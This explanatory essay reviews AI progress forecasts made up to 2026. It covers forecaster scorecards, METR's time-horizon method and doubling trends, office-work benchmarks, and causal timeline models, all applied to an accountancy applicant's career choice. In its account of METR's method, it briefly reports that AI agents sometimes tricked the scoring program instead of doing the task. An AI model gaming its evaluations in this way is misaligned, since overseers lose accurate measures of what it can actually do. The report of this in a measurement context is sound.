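Cotra's central forecast for 2026 lasted seven weeks. On 14 January she predicted the longest time horizon, at 50% success on software tasks, that METR would report by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then just under five hours. Continuing the long-run trend would give a little less than 20 hours by December, but she chose a median of 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

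On 5 March, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast from 24 hours to a guess of more than 100 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. At least some of the time, it had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

Cotra had revised the January forecast, but events had not yet proved it wrong. The 12-hour estimate was still below the bottom of Cotra's range. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would have meant almost no improvement on the previous model. METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models, so its measurements may never show whether 24 or 100 hours was the better forecast. The January figure had become implausible because there were still ten months of progress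 to come at the new pace.

Todd's comparison covers the same period. He went back to an article of March 2025 in which he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He judged that about three of its informal projections for 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. He then took the forecasts that he had made as a member of the LEAP panel from August 2025, and set them beside those of the other panellists:

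| Measure | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Outcome within his range | 5.7% |
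| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The outcomes for three of Todd's five forecasts look likely to fall within the ranges he gave. The other two forecasts, on mathematics and programming, were much too low. Only the revenue forecast may turn out too high.

Todd's forecast of a 32% FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was too low. The AI Digest respondents, who answered more than six months before he did, had expected 40% by the end of 2025. They forecast more accurately with less information, so the pace of progress was at least partly foreseeable.

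Todd blames two habits. He often forecast halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, although on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so early gains look smaller than they are.

The biggest errors concerned research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027, for a squared error of 0.86. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026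 AI probably still couldn't write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science venue.

The LEAP experts' forecast of a 60% chance by 2040 was closer, but it is hard to score because it doesn't include the probability they gave to 2026. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the mathematical progress. When Schmidt made that prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

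### How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

Todd published in October 2026, but several of his questions were about the end of the year. By October, a score could already have passed the forecast, showing that the forecast was too low, but no forecast could yet be shown to be too high because scores could still rise for two more months. The 2022 tournament has a similar problem with the olympiad. A question about the year of an event can be resolved early only if the event happens early, so the first questions to resolve will tend to make forecasters look too cautious.

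This means that a count of "too slow" and "too fast" forecasts will lean towards "too slow" if it is taken before the deadlines. It doesn't account for the large misses, such as FrontierMath, which would have been far above 32% in December whatever happened in the meantime.

Records of people predicting bold events within a year lean the other way. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with a few predictions for the next year. It has graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report lists timing as the most common fault. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. This was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

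In a July 2026 breakdown, the authors scored 75% on products and company behaviour, 63% on research, and only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The geopolitics and investment scores cover just four predictions each. The authors mark their own work and give no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 57% is good. A forecaster who predicts only near-certainties could score 95% and tell readers very little.

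Company leaders' forecasts look worst when someone collects their most famous statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small website that tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal was correct. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

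Todd judges company leaders more kindly, by a looser standard. He says anyone who had assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. A prediction that comes true a year late is nearly right by that standard but wrong on a scorecard with deadlines. The difference matters for planning, because a year's delay hardly affects a 40-year career but could decide whether a two-year course is worthwhile.

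The most prominent predictions are the most likely to be extreme. A list of sceptics' predictions would show the opposite error, underestimating AI. For instance, *2025 in AI predictions* gives the verdict "false" to Jessica Taylor's 2023 prediction that AI would still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy.

Whether forecasters guess too high or too low also depends on what they are forecasting. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier AI prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If the organisers had asked only about benchmarks, the tournament would have looked like evidence that people underestimate AI in general.

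### How few separate outcomes there are

Many of these scorecards count the same events. The AI Digest respondents, Cotra, and Todd's fellow panellists all underestimated revenue, but they were forecasting the same few companies. Similarly, a single new model can break the record on several benchmarks in a week. Hundreds of people were wrong about AI in 2025 and 2026, but mostly about three developments: the faster trend in capability after 2024, the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the sudden success in mathematics.

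Three errors in the same direction are weak evidence that forecasters are permanently biased. Alexander found that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted developments too early about as often as too late, and the AI Digest respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025. Forecasters seem to do worst when the pace of progress changes. They underestimated progress after it sped up, and they could overestimate it if it slows.

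The ranking of forecasters may not last either. In 2022, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI results. By the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found the reverse on one closely related question. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Someone who ignored superforecasters because of the 2022 results would have discarded the earliest of these forecasts.

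Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that the most accurate forecasters can be given more weight on longer-range questions. The idea is sensible, but the evidence so far gives little support for that weighting. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views about risks to humanity by 2100. Those views concern catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, but in the AI Digest survey, too, people with early and late dates for HLMI forecast 2025 about equally well.

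### Whether the scores stand for work

Most of the striking underestimates of AI progress concern benchmarks, whose tasks tend to be tidier than jobs. RE-Bench, for example, measures skills used in AI research, but its problems have clear goals and quick feedback. Real projects can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once. Epoch AI therefore warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can automate AI research.

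Cotra found that the amount of work AI agents could do varied widely even within software. When Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, she thought agents could already do more than 100 hours' worth of work on certain very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler. The low rate of fully correct answers in *APEX-Accounting* suggests that an accountant's month-end close is much harder to specify precisely than such projects.

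Customers paid far more for AI than even enthusiasts had predicted, which is evidence against the view that models become impressive quickly but useful slowly. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than a test score, though it doesn't show whether customers use AI to replace employees, to help them or to try something new.

Forecasts have missed by less on measures closer to ordinary work. Most forecasters expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. By comparison, a FrontierMath score reached nearly three times Todd's forecast, months before the forecast date.

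Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now, and in October 2026 he reported that there hadn't been one. The same people could greatly underestimate how fast AI would improve and still be right about the labour market. The accountancy applicant therefore can't assume that the forecast date for accountancy jobs is too late by as much as the mathematics forecasts were.

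## Extrapolating measured progress

Instead of relying on forecasters, a reader can measure how fast AI has been improving and assume it will continue at the same rate. People most often do this with METR's time horizons, because hours of human work are easier to relate to a job than a benchmark percentage is.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR applies it. METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has self-contained instructions and an answer that a program can score.

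METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

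ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(T)

Here p is the probability of success, T is the task length measured in human time, and a and b are the numbers that best fit that agent's results. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula assumes each doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same proportion. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 80%.

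For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply that each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs for the task, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the tasks that the agent reliably completes, but only after finding out which ones they are.

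### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using a larger suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but this agreement is less reassuring because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models without retesting them. For models released since 2023, the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

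*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of another METR update, published on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

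| Date of estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval: 107 to 161) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent leading models, on the new suite | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

The main change in the table is between the long-run rate and the rate since 2023 or 2024. The table doesn't show that progress sped up again during 2026, because the November figure lies between the two January figures for recent models and comes from different tasks. Some coverage obscures even the main change. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but it was seven.

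### Turning the trend into a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon at a future date t is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀, and d is the doubling time. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, which is about 23 months if d is seven months and about 12 months if d is 3.6 months.

Requiring more reliability adds further doublings. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes would have had to double about 2.5 times to match its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which adds about 17 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. GPT-5's fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of only about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately, but the calculation shows how much a date can depend on the permitted error rate. In accountancy, where a client may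 not accept one wrong tax return in five, even 80% could be far too low.

The accountancy applicant might extend the trend from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 to the end of the course three years later:

- doubling every 7 months: 40 × 2^(36/7) ≈ 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work
- doubling every 3.6 months: 40 × 2^(36/3.6) ≈ 41,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work

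The two answers differ by a factor of 29, although both rates come from METR's measurements. An error in the starting horizon matters much less. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, each milestone would arrive 12 to 23 months later than the formula gives, however far away it was. An error in the doubling time shifts distant milestones more than near ones.

The formula also assumes that the trend will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a particular date. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that would mark an S-shaped curve. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the trend could still turn out to be S-shaped.

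*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four plausible curves to the January data. The curves match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The doubling time could also keep shrinking if AI speeds up AI research, as Lifland and colleagues expect. The trend is therefore more useful for forecasting the next year or so than the middle of a career.

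### Where the measurements run out

Estimates for the best models depend on the longest tasks, which METR knows least about. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take at least eight hours, and it used estimates for the rest. Most human times in the November suite are also estimates, according to Faisal.

Timing four people on a 40-hour task takes about 160 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail.

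The shortage of tasks that the best models can't do also makes their horizons less certain. In January, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about five hours, with a 95% interval from just under three hours to more than 12. The interval was even wider for its successor, which Cotra used when she raised her forecast. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but their human completion times are estimated, which introduces a different source of error.

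Near that ceiling, small choices in the analysis start to matter. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models' (METR, 2026).

An agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, even if it has become no worse at short ones. METR's logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately, and improvement on very long tasks flattens the whole curve. METR (2026) acknowledges this flaw and explains that the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought. Moss argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. This matters for career planning because the 80% figure is closer to what an employer needs than the 50% figure, but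 less trustworthy.

### Two checks on the trend

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, and replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They repeatedly fitted the curve to about four-fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest. On average, the curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

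The new curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

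This changes the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the flexible curve give almost the same results. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a score for each model's overall ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, those scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

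Their work does raise a problem for long extrapolations. The relationship between length and difficulty is roughly constant for tasks of up to about 30 hours, but it may not hold for longer ones. A year-long project might be only slightly harder for an AI than a month-long one, or far harder. Until somebody finds out which, the 20-year horizon in the applicant's calculation has no clear meaning.

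They also counted how often an agent's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed. If length alone determined an agent's chance of success, and every run were independent, this would happen in about 60% of the sets of runs. The actual figure was 83%, so some feature of the tasks other than their length has a large effect on whether an agent can do them.

A second check, from late November, concerned the human times. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from a few people or an estimate, and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results:

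- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Even the factor of 2.3 would shift a forecast date by only about four months at the November rate, or eight months at the original rate.

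An error in the task-length estimates would be more serious if it were larger for longer tasks. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished them faster than a typical expert. If so, the longest tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR estimates, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

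Measuring progress with a different formula gives similar results in at least one other field. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a collection of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's method with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. Both methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Neither ranking explains why models fail at longer problems, so it can't help anyone predict whether the trend will break.

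### Tidy tasks and work that needs judgement

Like most benchmark tasks, METR's are tidier than real work and rarely involve other people. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier of these tasks. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

METR compares AI with contractors who know nothing about the project when they begin, so the human times are closer to a new employee's than to an experienced colleague's. An accountant who has handled a client's books for years might need 20 minutes for a task that takes a contractor two hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon would then replace 20 minutes of the accountant's day.

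METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude between domains. It has found similar exponential trends outside software, starting from different levels. These trends would support using the doubling time for other kinds of work, but a critic of METR's chart, replying to readers of Transformer, argues that the other benchmarks share its faults. The critic says that many of their human completion times are guesses, that their tasks are also unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. If the critic is right, the agreement between domains is much weaker evidence than it seems.

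The recent speed-up may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. The method is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, so progress on such work may still be closer to the older, slower rate.

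METR's November update included a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

They are improving at these tasks, however. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while a year earlier the models were "clearly below the bar". METR has too few judgement tasks to calculate a doubling time for them, and nobody else has a trend line yet for this kind of work, which includes an accountant deciding whether a client's explanation is believable.

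For some work, the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks and found that human time poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. METR found the same for questions about videos. Researchers can still calculate a time horizon for such work, but it is little help in predicting which tasks the AI can do.

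### Measures closer to office work

Two benchmarks from 2025 test the products of ordinary work more directly. OpenAI's *GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or building a financial spreadsheet. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupation, and those in the published subset take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

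In the original results, graders rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Percentages can't keep doubling, so these scores don't give a rate comparable to METR's, but they show rapid progress well outside software.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives a very different result. It tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid a person to complete, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. That score is from October 2025,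 and several generations of models have come out since.

Project length explains only part of the gap between the two benchmarks. GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks implies a success rate of about 21% at 11.5 hours, but it succeeded on only 1.7% of the freelance projects. Many of those projects needed video, sound or three-dimensional models, which are far from GPT-5's strengths in text and code. Each project also had to be good enough to deliver as a whole. *GDPval* supplies the background documents and asks for one piece of work, so the model doesn't have to discover what the client left out.

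An accountant's written work is more like the tasks in *GDPval*, so its scores are the more relevant of the two. *APEX-Accounting* is closer still, and the best model of mid-2026 rarely got one of its month-end tasks entirely right. High scores on single documents evidently don't carry over to a long process in which every figure has to agree with the others.

AI companies have also begun to publish results from their own employees' work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its staff had assigned than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate METR-style 80% horizons for the companies' models. His estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted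 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

If AI's time horizon on real work followed METR's trend from a lower starting point, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. That would hardly alter a 40-year career plan. Naam argues that real work isn't keeping pace, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolation did between June and October. If so, the delay gets longer every month, and a date taken from METR's chart could be wrong by many years.

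Four months is a short time for judging a growth rate, and the comparison has other weaknesses. Naam responds to critics who say that the index may be a poor substitute for METR's own tests, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold the success rate down as the models improve.

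AI is improving on all these measures, but only METR's tidy tasks have a long enough record to support a doubling time. For office work, the applicant has a few scores from different years and a dispute over four months of company data. The applicant can infer from the time horizon that the tools may be much better by 2029, but can't yet infer how many of an accountant's tasks those tools will handle reliably.

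## Models that derive dates from causes

A causal model estimates how fast each source of AI progress is growing and calculates when their combined effect will be enough to reach a capability milestone. It can be used to estimate what would happen if companies spent less on chips, or if AI took over much of the research that improves AI. A trend line can't, because it shows how fast AI has improved but not why.

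### From computing power to a date

Most such models use effective compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system, adjusted for how much the developers' methods get out of each one. Effective compute grows when companies spend more on chips, when chips get cheaper and when researchers find better algorithms. Multiplying the yearly growth factors for these three gives an overall factor, g. If the best current system used C₀ operations and the milestone needs C*, the wait is:

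years = log(C* ÷ C₀) ÷ log(g)

Nobody has built the system yet, so C* is unknown, and modellers have often started from the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) lists some early attempts. In 1988 Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

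Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the brain, which depends partly on whether the system has to plan seconds or years ahead. She also included more exotic guesses, such as the total computation animal brains performed during evolution. She took a weighted average of these requirements and compared it with the supply of effective compute, starting from the roughly 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. Her median date was about 2050.

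### Which inputs were wrong

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares the report's inputs with later data. He relies on a 2025 report card in which John Crox graded researcher Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Crox took his figures for actual growth from Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
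| Computing power used in training | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| **Effective compute** | **3.6** | **10.7** |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they did not account for companies training their models for longer. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

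Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which measured how much less computing it took in 2019 to match a 2012 image-recognition program. The computing required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and image recognition was an easy one. Cotra assumed slower progress than the paper had measured, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

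A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the milestone needed a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3:

- growing 3.6-fold a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or about 2042
- growing 10.7-fold a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years, or about 2032

When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved by a similar amount, from 2043 to 2030.

If the requirement were ten times larger, the milestone would arrive only one or two years later. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's favourable verdict, arguing that estimating the requirement is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A thousandfold error would move the date by three to five years. This gives both sides some support, because the shift is substantial but smaller than the error from algorithms. Nobody can say how large the error in the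 requirement was, though, until someone builds the system.

The report also gave dates as early as today's typical forecasts less than a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Ranges would probably have shown how much the answer depended on the least researched input.

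### When AI does some of the research

Davidson's model added a feedback loop that Cotra's lacked, in which better AI does more of the research, so the research goes faster and AI improves sooner. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, focuses on this loop.

The model divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of an AI company's coding. The project calls this milestone the Automated Coder and defines it as the point when the company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the second, AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. That stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. The third covers how fast AI improves after that.

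The December 2025 version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusting it for possible slowdowns from shortages of chips, money or staff and possible speedups from AI's help. The modellers ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gave a range of dates. They based some of the inputs on data and described the rest as "intuitive guesses".

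In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so gives a date of spring 2028.

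The present uplift is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 on average, whereas a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so timing each task no longer shows how much time they save. Starting from 4 instead of 2 would move the date to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04 would move it to spring 2030.

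### METR's simpler model

The full AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the feedback loop but uses only eight. Thomas Kwa, who also worked on METR's time horizons, built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

The first equation gives the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ CS)^v)

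C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the software, so CS is effective compute. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v controls how quickly the share rises. The second equation gives the rate at which software improves:

rate of change of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers. They work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as much human attention when AI does half the tasks, and ten times as much when it does 90%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ideas run out. Faster software progress raises S, which raises f, which frees more human time.

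The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa made several cautious choices in the model. AI never does every task, its research taste isn't modeled separately, and growth in both staff and computing power slows after 2029. The date depends most on β and on how much effective compute must grow to automate more tasks. Setting β to 0.9, close to the top of its range, moves the date only to 2034. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

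That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Kwa took his model's inputs from other timeline models and from asking around, so his agreement with the AI Futures Project isn't fully independent. He also thought testing the model on past data was probably impossible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### How a speed-up changes the date

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a milestone was eight years away at the pace of progress before AI helped with research. The table compares no speed-up with a modest speed-up of 1.3 times and a strong one of 1.7 times. It also shows what happens if AI's contribution, the part of the multiplier above 1, doubles every year.

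| Speed-up at the end of 2026 | Date if the speed-up stays constant | Date if AI's contribution doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (1.0) | End of 2034 | End of 2034 |
| Modest (1.3) | Early 2033 | Late 2030 |
| Strong (1.7) | Autumn 2031 | End of 2029 |

In the bottom right-hand cell, progress in the first three years equals 1.7, 2.4 and 3.8 years at the old pace, or 7.9 years in total. The milestone then arrives at about the time the accountancy applicant qualifies, instead of five years later.

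A modest speed-up that keeps growing can bring an earlier date than a large one that stays constant. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both the size of today's speed-up and whether it will compound or run into limits, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

### Evidence from inside the companies

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

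METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

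A new technique can speed up progress without any feedback loop, so a faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI caused the change. Epoch AI attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But these models first appeared in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes much of their effect. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement very uncertain.

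Outsiders can't check the guess properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, without a lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

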